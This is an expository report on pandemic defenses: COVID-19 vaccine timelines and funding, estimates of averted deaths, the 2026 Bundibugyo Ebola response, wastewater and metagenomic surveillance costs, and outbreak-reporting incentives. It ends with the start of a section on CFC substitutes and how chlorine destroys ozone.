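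### From genome to authorization

Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus on January 11, 2020. The dates for Moderna's vaccine, which the company developed with the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), show how the rest of the year went:

| Step | Date in 2020 | Days after the genome |
|---|---|---|
| Antigen design complete | January 13 | 2 |
| First volunteer receives a dose | March 16 | 65 |
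| Large efficacy trial begins | July 27 | 198 |
| First efficacy result | November 16 | 310 |
| US emergency authorization | December 18 | 342 |

Pfizer and BioNTech were slightly faster. Britain authorized their vaccine on December 2, 326 days after the genome was published, and the United States followed on December 11.

Developers normally test a vaccine in three phases: in a few dozen people to look for serious side effects, in several hundred to choose a dose, and then in thousands to find out whether it prevents disease. Pfizer and BioNTech combined the phases in a single trial, which began on April 29, according to *Vaccine Development against COVID-19*. In the final phase, they randomly assigned 43,548 people aged 16 and over to receive two doses, 21 days apart, of either the vaccine or salt water. The participants came from six countries, as *RNA-Based COVID-19 vaccine candidates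 with clinical phase trials in progress* describes, but most were American.

*Targeting COVID-19 Vaccine Hesitancy in Minority Populations in the US* reports that in one trial, 8 people in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group fell ill with COVID-19. The groups were almost equal in size, so the efficacy was 1 − 8/162, or about 95 percent. *Analysing the Launch of COVID-19 Vaccine National Rollouts* reports an efficacy of 94.1 percent in Moderna's trial of 30,420 people. These results show strong protection against illness over the first few months, but the trials could not show how long protection would last or how well it would work against later variants.

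A trial like Pfizer's ends when enough participants have become ill, so it takes less time when the disease is spreading fast. The severity of the epidemic helped Pfizer get a result quickly. With half as many infections in the population, the company would have needed about twice as much time or twice as many volunteers.

Moderna designed its vaccine in two days, while 277 of the 342 days passed between the first trial dose and authorization. The mRNA platform also saved time in making the first batches, but an older technology was nearly as fast. China's Sinopharm grew the coronavirus and killed it with chemicals, a method used long before mRNA vaccines. Its vaccine entered human trials in April 2020 and received conditional approval in China at the end of December. Its efficacy was lower, at about 79 percent, although trials in different places are hard to compare.

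So the new platforms were only part of the reason vaccines were developed so quickly in 2020. Money and urgency allowed every kind of developer to run steps in parallel that companies usually run one after another. The advantage of mRNA was clearer in 2022, when regulators already trusted the vaccines. On June 30 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked manufacturers to add the spike of the newest Omicron variants to their boosters. It authorized the updated boosters 62 days later without a new efficacy trial, relying on studies of earlier versions and on animal data. By then, about nine months had passed since scientists first reported Omicron, most of them before the FDA's request.

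### Paying before anyone knew what would work

A company normally waits for good trial results before it manufactures a vaccine in bulk, because most candidates fail. In 2020 governments took over much of that risk, partly by directly funding research, trials and factories. The US biodefense agency BARDA awarded more than $10 billion for COVID-19 vaccines, according to *Global COVID-19 Vaccine Inequity*, and Moderna was among the recipients.

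Governments also signed advance purchase contracts for vaccines that regulators had not yet authorized. Pfizer took no American development money, though its partner BioNTech received up to €375 million from the German government. In July 2020 the United States agreed to pay $1.95 billion for the first 100 million doses of the companies' vaccine, but only if regulators authorized it and the companies delivered it. Pfizer still carried the risk of failure, but it had a buyer if the vaccine succeeded. By early February 2021 the United States had ordered 300 million doses of each mRNA vaccine.

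Suppose that starting production early costs $1 billion, that the vaccine has a 50 percent chance of failing, and that an early start brings it forward by three months. The expected waste is $500 million, which is a large loss for most companies but tiny compared with what three months of a pandemic cost a large economy. Governments could also reduce their risk by funding several vaccines. The US program Operation Warp Speed backed several companies and technologies, so the failure of Merck's candidates in January 2021 did little harm.

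The effect of the purchases is hard to separate from that of other government actions. The purchases probably mattered more for the number of doses available in early 2021 than for the date of authorization, which depended on the trials. They also did not settle who should benefit from public investment. *If Left Unchecked* (Ramachandran, 2023) describes the anger when Moderna planned to raise the price of its vaccine by nearly 400 percent, even though NIH scientists had helped develop it and taxpayers had contributed billions of dollars.

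### How many deaths did the vaccines avert?

*Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known estimate. *Global estimates of lives and life-years saved* (Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues, 2024) gives a much lower one, and a medical journal published it in 2025 with the same main result.

| | Watson and colleagues | Ioannidis and colleagues |
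|---|---|---|
| Method | simulate each country's epidemic with and without vaccines | multiply estimates of infection, fatality and effectiveness for each age group |
| Period | December 2020 to December 2021 | start of vaccination to October 2024 |
| Area | 185 countries and territories, without China | whole world |
| Protection of unvaccinated people | included | left out |
| Deaths averted | 14.4 million or 19.8 million | 2.5 million (range 1.4 to 4.0 million) |

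Watson and colleagues worked out how fast the virus must have spread in each country to produce the recorded deaths. They simulated the same epidemic without vaccines and counted the additional deaths. Using official COVID-19 deaths, they estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths. Many countries record deaths poorly, so the team also used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in a normal year. This raised the estimate to 19.8 million, or 63 percent of the 31.4 million people who would have died without vaccines.

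Ioannidis and colleagues used a simpler formula:

lives saved = people vaccinated × share who would have been infected × share of those who would have died × effectiveness of the vaccine against death

For example, suppose 1 million people are vaccinated. Without the vaccine, 20 percent of them would have been infected, and 2 percent of those infected would have died. A vaccine that prevents 75 percent of these deaths saves 1,000,000 × 0.20 × 0.02 × 0.75 = 3,000 lives. If 40 percent would have been infected, it saves 6,000.

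The second estimate covers a longer period, which should have made it higher, so the difference between the totals understates the disagreement. About 1.1 million of its 2.5 million averted deaths fell in the period before Omicron, which roughly matches the first year of vaccination. For that year, the two estimates differ by a factor of at least 13. Indirect protection explains little of the gap, since Watson and colleagues attributed 79 percent of their 19.8 million averted deaths to the direct protection of vaccinated people.

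Most of the difference comes from assumptions about what would have happened without vaccines. Ioannidis and colleagues assumed that only 20 percent of people would have caught the virus before Omicron. They also used lower fatality rates, and lower vaccine effectiveness to account for fading protection. Watson and colleagues assumed that people would have mixed just as much without vaccines, which is unlikely. Britain, for instance, lifted its restrictions in 2021 because most adults had been vaccinated, and it would probably have kept some of them without vaccines. The Watson model therefore probably overstates the deaths averted in such countries, although longer restrictions would also have caused harm.

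But the lower estimate looks too low. Ioannidis and colleagues cite one study that found 1.6 million deaths averted in 34 European countries and territories by March 2023, and another that found 1.18 million in Latin America and the Caribbean by May 2022. The total of about 2.8 million is more than their central estimate for the whole world, though these regions have less than a quarter of the world's population. The true number is probably somewhere between the two global estimates, and even the lowest figure is more than a million lives.

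Neither estimate measures the benefit of platforms, because both count every vaccine, including conventional ones such as Sinopharm's. Without mRNA and vector vaccines, the world would still have had others, though they would probably have been less effective and available in smaller quantities. COVID-19 killed well under 1 percent of humanity, so its vaccines are good evidence about severe pandemics but weaker evidence about one that could threaten civilization.

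### Doses that arrived late

By December 2021, 69 percent of people in high-income countries were fully vaccinated, compared with fewer than 4 percent in low-income ones. COVAX, an international vaccine-sharing program, had aimed to cover at least 20 percent of people in poorer countries by the end of the year. Watson and colleagues blame the shortfall on rich countries that had secured much of the supply, manufacturers that did not fulfill their contracts, and doses that arrived late or close to expiry. Some people also refused the vaccine.

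Forty-one countries missed the COVAX target, and in the model about 157,000 people died as a result. The World Health Organization (WHO) had set a higher target of vaccinating 40 percent of every country's population, and meeting it would have saved about 600,000 more people. That is only 3 percent of the model's global total of lives saved, but in low-income countries it would have more than doubled the number, from about 180,000 to 380,000. The advance purchases that sped up production had also given the buyers earlier access to doses.

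A durable, easily delivered vaccine helped eradicate smallpox. A smallpox vaccine had existed since 1796, but it spoiled quickly in hot climates. In the 1950s Leslie Collier of the Lister Institute in London developed a reliable way to freeze-dry it, and the dried vaccine could last for weeks without refrigeration. The bifurcated needle, invented by Benjamin Rubin at the American company Wyeth in the 1960s, held a small drop of vaccine between two prongs. It needed only about a quarter as much vaccine as earlier methods, and people without medical training could quickly learn to use it. WHO began an intensified campaign in 1967, when smallpox still killed roughly two million people a year, and declared the disease eradicated in 1980. The campaign also succeeded because smallpox had no animal host, its rash made cases easy to find, and vaccinators learned to concentrate on each patient's contacts.

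### The 100 Days Mission meets Ebola

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), a partnership that funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, wants to cut the time needed to make a vaccine available from almost a year to about three months. CEPI's *Building Crisis-Ready Coalitions* (2026) defines the 100 Days Mission as making safe, effective and accessible vaccines available within the first 100 days of a pandemic threat. For COVID-19, this would have meant a vaccine by April 20, 2020, when the official global death toll was about 170,000. The toll had reached about 1.5 million by the time Britain authorized the first mRNA vaccine.

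Meeting the goal depends on doing more of the work in the years before an outbreak. Researchers would test prototype vaccines for each dangerous family of viruses, learn which immune responses predict protection, and keep factories and trial sites ready. Regulators might then accept evidence from a related vaccine in place of some of the usual trials, much as the FDA did with the 2022 boosters.

An outbreak in 2026 has tested this preparation. On May 15 the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the better-known Zaire form of Ebola. No vaccine had been approved for Bundibugyo. *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* (Lurie and Kelland, 2026) reports that CEPI awarded its first contracts within two weeks, and that the Serum Institute of India took 14 days to make enough of Oxford's vector vaccine for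 the first trials. Volunteers received the first doses 80 days after the first reported case. In the West African epidemic of 2014 to 2016, the same step took more than twice as long, even though work on a vaccine had already begun.

At day 100 no vaccine had been approved, and CEPI was short of $128 million for its program. Lurie and Kelland, who work for CEPI and were arguing for more funding, concede that contact tracing and other basic measures were too weak to support a vaccine rollout. In mid-October the efficacy trial was still waiting for approval, according to CEPI's *Final preparations underway for pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial* (2026). The trial began later that month with Ervebo, a vaccine licensed for the Zaire virus. Oxford's vaccine was added on November 30, 199 days after the declaration.

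By September 13, the epidemic had grown to more than 7,200 confirmed cases and 3,500 deaths, according to CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026). By November 29, according to Xinhua's *First vaccine targeting Bundibugyo Ebola virus enters efficacy trial in DR Congo* (2026), it had reached 12,366 cases and 6,082 deaths, making it the second-largest Ebola epidemic on record.

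The trial gives vaccines to the contacts of confirmed patients, much like the method used against smallpox. The manufacturer has already made about 620,000 doses of Oxford's vaccine (CEPI, *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC*, 2026), so a good result could lead quickly to wider use. Doses of Moderna's mRNA vaccine have also reached the DRC and should enter the trial soon. The platforms have worked as intended up to the first human doses. Later steps have taken longer than the entire 100 days, in a region where conflict and weak health services would slow any response.

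### The end of new federal mRNA projects

On August 5, 2025, while CEPI was expanding its plans, the US health department (HHS) announced that it was winding down mRNA vaccine development at BARDA (HHS, 2025). The decision affected 22 projects worth nearly $500 million, including an mRNA vaccine against H5N1 bird flu and proposals from Pfizer and Sanofi (Bloomberg Law, *HHS Cancels mRNA Vaccine Projects Worth About $500 Million*, 2025). In May, HHS had already revoked a contract of nearly $600 million with Moderna for a bird flu vaccine, according to The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts*.

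The department argued that mRNA vaccines do not work against respiratory infections such as COVID-19 and flu. This is partly true of catching the coronavirus, since protection faded within months and new variants partly escaped it, but it poorly describes protection against death. Even Ioannidis and colleagues, the more skeptical of the two teams, assumed that vaccination halved the risk of death during the Omicron period and found a major overall benefit.

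The cuts did not end American work on mRNA. Some late-stage contracts continued, though BARDA would start no new mRNA projects, according to the American Hospital Association's *HHS to stop funding mRNA vaccine development under BARDA*. The Washington Post's *RFK Jr. announces end to some mRNA contracts* (2025) reports that the announcement did not affect mRNA projects funded by other parts of HHS. In 2026 a panel of FDA advisers unanimously supported Moderna's flu vaccine, according to BioPharma Dive's *Vaccine development*. The State Department also backs CEPI's Bundibugyo program, and CEPI is paying for Moderna's candidate.

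Companies have a reason to develop seasonal flu vaccines because they have customers every year. A vaccine for a pandemic that may never come has few buyers except governments, and BARDA supported the development of such vaccines. Other donors have replaced some of the money. In September 2026, Norway and Britain together pledged up to $240 million for CEPI's work from 2027 to 2031 (CEPI, 2026). That is about half the value of the projects cancelled in August 2025, and it has to cover every type of vaccine.

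### Would a fast platform help against a deliberate attack?

Developers can design a vaccine from a genetic sequence without knowing where the pathogen came from. If someone released a known virus, or a close relative of one that researchers had studied, a platform should work about as well as it would in a natural outbreak. A country that could produce a vaccine quickly might also deter an attack by making it less likely to succeed.

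An attacker can choose a disease for which vaccines work poorly. Scientists have known the genome of HIV since 1985 and still have no vaccine, because a platform can't show them which antigen will protect people. An attacker could also start outbreaks in many places at once, leaving less time to respond. One group might be able to start an epidemic, while the defenders would have to make and distribute billions of doses. A year after the first COVID-19 vaccination outside a trial, 44 percent of the world's population had not received a dose.

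The greatest difficulty is producing a vaccine in time. If 100 people are infected and the number doubles every week, about 2 million will be infected after 100 days. If masks, isolation and other measures lengthen the doubling time to three weeks, the number is only about 2,700. A vaccine that arrives on day 100 can still prevent most of the harm in the slower outbreak, but may come too late for many people in the faster one. Early detection also helps, because work on the vaccine can start when fewer people are infected.

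Risk compensation is also possible, since a government that could secretly vaccinate its own population might be more willing to use a contagious weapon. This seems a smaller concern than the lack of time, because vaccination on that scale would be hard to hide and the virus could change as it spread. Defense ministries have reason to take part in the 100 Days Mission in any case, and a joint project of CEPI, RAND Europe and Brown University is studying how they could work with health agencies, according to Brown University Pandemic Center's *Report Release* (2026). For a deliberately made pathogen, a fast platform looks valuable mainly as a second line of defense, after protective equipment and other measures that work before anyone has identified an antigen.

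## Pathogen surveillance

Pathogen surveillance is the search for signs of infectious disease in a population, so that health officials can respond while few people are infected. Work on a vaccine for an outbreak can't start until someone notices the outbreak. Like an asteroid survey, surveillance is a defensive technology, but while the sky is open to any observer, outbreaks begin inside countries whose governments may prefer to keep them quiet.

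### What each method can detect

In clinical reporting, the oldest method, doctors and laboratories tell health authorities about certain diagnoses and unusual clusters of illness. This works only if patients seek care, a doctor suspects something unusual and a laboratory has the right test. In the 2026 Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, doctors attributed some early cases to malaria or typhoid, and laboratories first tested for the more common type of Ebola. *WHO says Congo's fast-moving Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared* (Same Bagalwa and Banchereau, 2026) reports that genetic sequencing traced the outbreak back to February, about three months before the official declaration. The exact start is still disputed, according to allAfrica's *Congo's Ebola Epidemic May Have Gone Undetected for Months* (2026). Even in October, when the whole region was on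 alert, Nigeria's first patient was not tested until 13 days after falling ill (The Straits Times' *Late detection in Nigeria raises alarm as Ebola spreads across Africa*, 2026).

Other systems scan news and informal reports. ProMED, which infectious-disease specialists founded in 1994, publishes expert-reviewed reports from readers, local media and officials. The Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN), which Canada set up with WHO in the late 1990s, uses software to search the news in several languages and analysts to judge the results. These systems are cheap and fast, and a government can't easily block them. But they find only what somebody has already noticed, and analysts must separate real outbreaks from many rumors.

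Laboratories sequence pathogens from patients and publish the genomes, which lets scientists see how cases are related, whether a new variant is spreading and roughly when an outbreak began. By June 2023, laboratories had shared over 15.8 million genomes of the COVID-19 virus through GISAID, a database originally built for influenza, according to *Surveillance for variants of SARS-CoV-2 to inform risk assessments*. Coverage was very uneven, and *Global landscape of SARS-CoV-2 genomic surveillance and data sharing* found that most countries sequenced only a small share of their cases and that many did not publish their data.

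Wastewater tests don't depend on patients, because infected people shed viruses into the sewers whether or not they feel ill. One sample can cover a whole city. Most programs use PCR, a technique that copies a chosen stretch of genetic material until there is enough to measure. Results usually reach health authorities five to seven days after the material enters the sewer, according to *A 1-year study on SARS-CoV-2 variant shifts in wastewater*. These targeted tests can't find a virus nobody thought to look for, and they can't show who is infected.

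Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample without a preselected target. Computers compare the resulting fragments, called reads, with the genomes of known organisms. Analysts can look for reads that are suspicious in themselves, such as those with signs of genetic engineering, or for sequences that become more common from week to week. The method can therefore find a new virus, but the virus is hard to pick out. *Wastewater Metavirome Diversity* explains that nearly all the genetic material in sewage comes from bacteria, and that most of the viruses there infect bacteria, not people.

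### What twenty days of warning are worth

If infections double every three days, an outbreak takes about 20 days (log<sub>2</sub> 100 ≈ 6.6 doublings) to grow from 0.01 percent of a population to 1 percent. In a city of 1 million people, a system that detects the outbreak at 0.01 percent instead of 1 percent finds it after 100 infections instead of 10,000. Health workers might be able to trace the contacts of 100 people, but would be unlikely to manage it for 10,000.

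Delays after detection quickly use up this advantage. If it takes ten days to process the sample, confirm the result and decide what to do, infections grow tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, before the city responds.

The 20 days of warning save lives only if officials act on them. To do that, officials need to believe the signal, have the authority and money to respond, and have measures that work against the disease, such as isolation, protective equipment or treatment. If the city's measures stop the growth, starting them 20 days earlier means about a hundredth as many infections by the time growth stops. The warning makes no difference if officials still wait until the hospitals fill up, as they would have without it.

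The gain also depends on the disease. *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens* (Demarsh, Nascimento de Lima et al., 2026) modeled three ways to detect a new virus in a deployed military force. One began sequencing when people reported symptoms, another when wearable sensors picked up physical changes, and the third sampled the environment continuously. Environmental sampling was the fastest for a virus like the original COVID-19 strain, followed by the sensors. Their lead over symptom reports shrank when the virus spread very easily, gave most people symptoms or had a short latent period. Sampling sewage is therefore most valuable for infections that spread while few people show symptoms. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, a research group that develops such systems, is particularly worried about a virus like a faster-spreading HIV, which could infect a large part of the population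 before many people fell ill.

### Early signals of SARS and COVID-19

SARS, a severe pneumonia caused by a coronavirus, emerged in the Chinese province of Guangdong in November 2002. GPHIN picked up Chinese reports of an unusual flu outbreak that month, but nobody recognized their importance. On February 10, 2003, ProMED published a reader's question about rumors of deaths and closed hospitals in Guangzhou. The next day China reported 305 cases and five deaths. WHO issued a global alert on March 12 and declared the disease contained in July, after about 8,100 cases and 774 deaths.

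The alert helped health workers stop SARS by finding and isolating patients. This worked partly because people with SARS were most infectious after they had become visibly ill. The same measures would have worked less well against a virus that spreads before symptoms appear, as the COVID-19 virus does.

The first public warning of COVID-19 came much faster. On December 30, 2019, health officials in Wuhan circulated internal notices about a pneumonia of unknown cause. The notices leaked online, and ProMED published a report within hours. WHO learned of the outbreak the next day. But people had been falling ill for weeks, and Wuhan's hospitals had made little use of a system China had built after SARS for reporting such cases directly to national authorities.

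Information then came out slowly. Chinese laboratories had most of the virus's genome by the first days of January, but a team in Shanghai published it only on January 11, without official permission. The next day, officials ordered the team's laboratory to close. On January 20, China confirmed that the virus was spreading between people. If infections doubled every three days, they would have grown eightfold in the nine days between the genome's publication and that announcement.

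WHO declared an international emergency on January 30, but most countries did little to prepare until March. Taiwan had begun checking passengers from Wuhan on December 31. Earlier detection might have helped contain the virus in Wuhan, but most other countries would have benefited more from acting on the warning they had than from a better detector.

### Polio in sewage, influenza in cattle

Sewage monitoring has been most useful against polio, because most infected people have no symptoms. In 2013 Israel's monitoring program found poliovirus in sewage from the town of Rahat. The government started a mass vaccination campaign, and no child was paralyzed. The early signal was very useful because Israel had a targeted test, a vaccine and a health service that could deliver it.

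In New York State in 2022, the first warning of polio was a
 patient with paralysis. Laboratories then tested stored sewage samples, which the state had collected to monitor COVID-19, and found that the virus had been present for weeks before the patient fell ill. Nobody had checked the samples for polio before then. David Larsen, an epidemiologist who works with the state, says that without wastewater testing nobody would have known how far the virus had spread (The Sick Times' *Wastewater testing is vital for public health* (2026)).

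Monitoring of H5N1 bird flu in American dairy cows was much weaker. In early 2024, farmers in Texas noticed cows eating less and giving less milk. The US Department of Agriculture confirmed H5N1 on March 25, but genetic evidence suggested that the virus had moved from birds to cattle around the end of 2023. In April, government scientists found fragments of the virus in about one in five samples of store-bought milk. Pasteurization had made the milk safe, but the result meant that the infection had spread far beyond the few dozen reported herds.

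Farmers had reasons not to test. A positive result could restrict the movement of their cattle, and at first they received no compensation for lost milk. The federal government soon required tests for milking cows that crossed state lines, but it did not begin a national milk testing program until December. The virus did not start spreading between people, so the delay did not lead to a pandemic. *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics* (Grimm) uses the monitoring of H5N1 as an example of detection that is still months too slow.

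### The price of finding an unknown virus

The best published estimates of what it costs to find a new virus in sewage come from *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, by Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues. They combined sequencing data from four wastewater studies with estimates of how many people had each virus at the time. When 1 percent of people caught the COVID-19 virus in a week, its share of all sequencing reads ranged from 3.8 × 10<sup>−10</sup> to 2.4 × 10<sup>−7</sup> (about one read in 4 million), depending on the study.

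The team counted a virus as detected once it had produced 100 reads. At the higher share, this takes about 100 ÷ (2.4 × 10<sup>−7</sup>) ≈ 420 million reads a week. Detection at 0.01 percent takes a hundred times as many, or 42 billion. The Nucleic Acid Observatory puts the price of sequencing at just under $1,000 per billion read pairs, which gives about $42,000 a week, or $2.2 million a year. That is close to the study's own lowest estimate:

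| Yearly cost for one site | Detection at 1 percent infected | Detection at 0.01 percent infected |
|---|---|---|
| Virus like norovirus, which spreads through feces | $52,000 to $141,000 | $141,000 to $5.9 million |
| Virus like the COVID-19 virus | $144,000 to $11.8 million | $2 million to over $1 billion |
| The same, with enrichment for known respiratory viruses | $69,000 to $101,000 | $69,000 to $287,000 |

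For a virus like the one that causes COVID-19, the 20 days in the earlier example would therefore cost at least $1.8 million a year per site. The upper figures come from a single study in Ohio. Grimm and colleagues think differences in sewers and laboratory methods explain much of the range, so a well-designed system should come closer to the lower end. Enrichment, which uses molecular probes to pull chosen viruses out of the sample, cuts the cost more than twentyfold, but only for those viruses. It may also make unknown viruses harder to find, and the ability to find them is part of what makes metagenomics useful.

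A network of American laboratories called CASPER already uses the method. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the USA* (2026) describes 1,206 samples from 27 sites. A typical sample gets about 1 billion read pairs, according to SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning*. By the most favorable estimate above, one such sample a week would detect a virus like the COVID-19 virus when about 0.4 percent of people were infected, which is well short of detecting it at 0.01 percent.

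Some results are better. SecureBio (2026), the nonprofit that helps run the network, reports that CASPER detected a single case of measles in an area with more than a million people. But SecureBio acknowledges that nobody knows how many other cases it missed. Measles is also a known virus that software can easily recognize. The fastest result so far took seven days from sample to warning. AI models now review suspicious reads first, which has cut human reviewers' work by about 80 percent.

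Sampling travelers may be a better way to catch a virus arriving from abroad. Grimm proposes spending $44 million a year on nasal swabs at 20 US airports. Simulations suggest this would detect a new respiratory virus before it had infected 0.015 percent of air travelers. Sampling aircraft wastewater at six airports, for another $10 million, would detect other pathogens before they had infected 0.04 percent of travelers. An advocate of the technology made these forecasts, but both programs would cost little compared with a pandemic.

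### Omicron and the penalty for reporting

In November 2021, scientists in South Africa and Botswana identified the Omicron variant within a week of noticing a rise in cases, according to *Rapid epidemic expansion of the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron variant in southern Africa*. The first confirmed sample dated from November 9. South Africa's report to WHO on November 24 was one of the fastest and most open of the pandemic, and WHO's advisers met two days later.

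Britain and many other countries responded by banning travel from southern Africa. *Omicron*, a paper on the episode, notes that Britain lifted its ban on December 15, when Omicron was already the dominant variant there. The ban may have delayed the variant by a few days, but it did not keep it out. The bans badly hurt tourism in southern Africa. *The End of the Beginning?* points out that patients there were also often the last to receive vaccines updated with the data their scientists had shared.

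A country can lose money by reporting an outbreak early, even when the world as a whole gains. Suppose, for illustration, that an early report saves the world $100 billion, and the reporting country receives 2 percent of that benefit. If travel bans then cost the country $5 billion, reporting leaves it $3 billion worse off. Other countries could pay it $4 billion in compensation and still be far better off, but no such scheme exists. The World Bank's pandemic insurance, which ran from 2017 to 2020, tied payments to deaths and international spread, so it paid out for COVID-19 only in April 2020 and did not reward early reporting.

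The main rules on reporting outbreaks are the International Health Regulations, which WHO's members rewrote in 2005 after SARS. Countries must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event as a possible international emergency, and WHO may act on unofficial reports such as ProMED's. Countries are supposed to avoid travel and trade restrictions that go further than the risk requires. WHO can ask a country to justify its restrictions but can't punish it, and many countries banned travel from southern Africa after scientists there reported the Omicron variant in 2021.

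Amendments to the regulations that took effect in September 2025 created a higher level of alert, called a "pandemic emergency," and promised poorer countries more help with funding and medical supplies. The regulations still include no penalty for unjustified travel bans and no compensation for the countries they harm. The United States rejected the amendments and has since left WHO.

The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO's members adopted in May 2025, addresses another problem, which is that countries may withhold samples if they don't benefit from sharing them. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of H5N1 because companies were using such samples to develop vaccines that Indonesia could not afford. A 2011 agreement on influenza gave WHO a share of the resulting products in return for virus samples, and the new treaty would extend this kind of exchange to other pathogens. Countries would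 quickly share samples and genetic sequences. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would make 20 percent of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to WHO, at least half of it donated.

Countries can't sign the agreement until they have settled an annex that sets out the terms of this exchange. In May 2026 they extended their deadline for the annex by a year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes two competing proposals. African countries want to keep control of their samples and raw data, and to bind users from the start to share benefits. The European Union prefers to connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules, and warns that strict contracts at the earliest stages of research could slow the work or drive users to other sources. In September the negotiators were still discussing which pathogens the system should cover (Ramakrishnan,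 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). After another round in November, they repeated their aim of finishing by May 2027 (WHO, 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*). The agreement will then need 60 ratifications to take effect.

Both sides have a point. Poor countries learned from Omicron that they may get little in return for sharing data, while a slow approval process could use up the extra days of warning that surveillance provides. But neither proposal removes the fear of travel bans. Monitoring travelers abroad could weaken a government's incentive to hide an outbreak, because hiding it achieves little if other countries will soon find the virus in their own airports. Distant seismometers detect nuclear tests in a similar way, except that a virus has to leave the country before other countries can detect it.

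### Changes in American funding

The United States built a large wastewater system during the COVID-19 pandemic but has not given it a permanent budget. From 2021 to 2024 the federal government spent more than $500 million on it, according to the Washington Examiner's *CDC wastewater surveillance funding drying up* (2026). In June 2026 it had about 1,300 testing sites covering 144 million people. The Trump administration had proposed cutting the system's yearly funding from $125 million to $25 million in the 2026 budget (People's CDC's *Take Action By Jan 30!*). Congress rejected most of the proposed cuts to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) as a whole, but the wastewater program has relied largely on leftover pandemic money.

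Scientific societies have asked for at least $120 million for the CDC's wastewater surveillance program in 2027, less than a dollar for each person covered. The program has supporters in both parties, and the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., has told senators that he wants more wastewater surveillance. Many states have enough money to continue into 2027 or beyond. Still, *National COVID-19 trends, September 29* (Ladyzhets, 2026) reports that data from about 200 sites stopped temporarily while the CDC changed contractors. Other programs have shrunk. *Jon Ossoff rips RFK Jr. for scaling back of cyclosporiasis tracking program* (Carter, 2026) reports that in 2025 a federal network cut the number of causes of food poisoning it tracks from eight to two.

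The cuts abroad are more controversial. The US Agency for International Development (USAID), which the administration dismantled in 2025, had helped move samples from remote parts of the Congo to central laboratories. Grace Tran, who worked on Ebola preparedness there, believes the cuts are partly why the virus circulated for so long before anyone found it (Michigan Public, *U.S. aid cuts may have delayed detecting this Ebola outbreak*, 2026). But according to KION, a senior State Department official told reporters that no USAID employee or program in the region would have detected the virus.

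The Rift Valley Dispatch's *This Ebola Outbreak Is a Nightmare. Are Aid Cuts to Blame?* cites two outbreaks in late 2025 that health workers contained very quickly even after the aid cuts. One involved the common type of Ebola, for which tests and a vaccine were ready, so it is weak evidence about the rarer virus of 2026. The other, of Marburg virus in Ethiopia, is a better comparison because Marburg has no approved vaccine. The cuts probably lengthened the delay in the Congo, but wrong diagnoses and tests for the wrong virus would have caused some delay anyway.

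### Should scientists collect unknown animal viruses?

Most new human diseases come from animals, so some scientists want to find dangerous viruses before they reach people. From 2009 to 2020 a USAID program called PREDICT sampled wild animals, livestock and people in about 30 countries and found roughly 1,000 new viruses. In 2018 the founders of the Global Virome Project proposed a much larger search, estimating that mammals and birds carry more than 600,000 unknown viruses that could infect people. Some projects only read the viruses' genomes. Others also characterize the viruses, testing in the laboratory whether they could infect people.

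Supporters argue that this work shows where people are most exposed, so communities can reduce risky contact with animals. It can also help scientists choose which virus families to study for vaccines. PREDICT also trained laboratory staff who could respond to outbreaks. Supporters add that animal viruses infect people all the time, whether or not anyone studies them.

In 2018 the biologists Edward Holmes, Andrew Rambaut and Kristian Andersen objected that scientists can't predict which animal virus will cause a pandemic, and that money spent searching for such viruses would do more good if it went to monitoring people. Suppose that 10 out of 500,000 viruses could cause a pandemic, and that a test identifies all 10 but wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. The test would flag about 5,010 viruses, far too many to prepare for individually.

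A more serious objection is that finding viruses likely to cause pandemics could be dangerous. Collectors or laboratory workers might become infected. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warns that an attacker could use a public list of these viruses to choose which ones to make. Developers, meanwhile, could not fully test a vaccine against such a virus until it had started infecting people. USAID launched a $125 million successor to PREDICT in 2021 but ended it early, in 2023, after concerns about these risks.

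The two objections conflict somewhat, because poor predictions are of little use to an attacker and good ones could help defenders too. But an attacker needs only one virus from the list, while defenders would have to prepare for all of them, so better predictions may help attackers more. This is a reason for caution about characterization in particular. It applies much less to sampling people who work closely with animals, which both Holmes's group and many virus collectors support. It also applies less to sharing the genome of a virus that is already causing an outbreak, since the virus is already spreading and defenders need the information immediately.

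## Substitutes for ozone-destroying chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that contain chlorine, fluorine and carbon. Manufacturers once used them to cool refrigerators, propel paint and deodorant from spray cans, make foam and clean electronics. In the upper atmosphere they destroy ozone, the gas that shields the ground from much of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet light. The chemicals and methods that replaced CFCs are substitute technologies, since they serve the same purposes with less danger.

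CFCs themselves began as a safer substitute. Early refrigerators ran on ammonia, sulfur dioxide or methyl chloride, and leaks sometimes killed people. In 1928 Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, proposed CFCs, which are neither flammable nor very poisonous. They made leaks less dangerous but created a much larger problem by destroying ozone, which nobody recognized for more than 40 years.

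### How chlorine destroys ozone

CFCs react with almost nothing in the lower atmosphere, so they last long enough to drift up into the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light there breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom (Cl) then destroys ozone (O<sub>3</sub>) in two steps:

1. Cl + O<sub>3</sub> → ClO + O<sub>2</sub>
2. ClO + O → Cl + O<sub>2</sub>

The second step frees the chlorine atom to react with another ozone molecule. One chlorine atom may destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules before it leaves the stratosphere.

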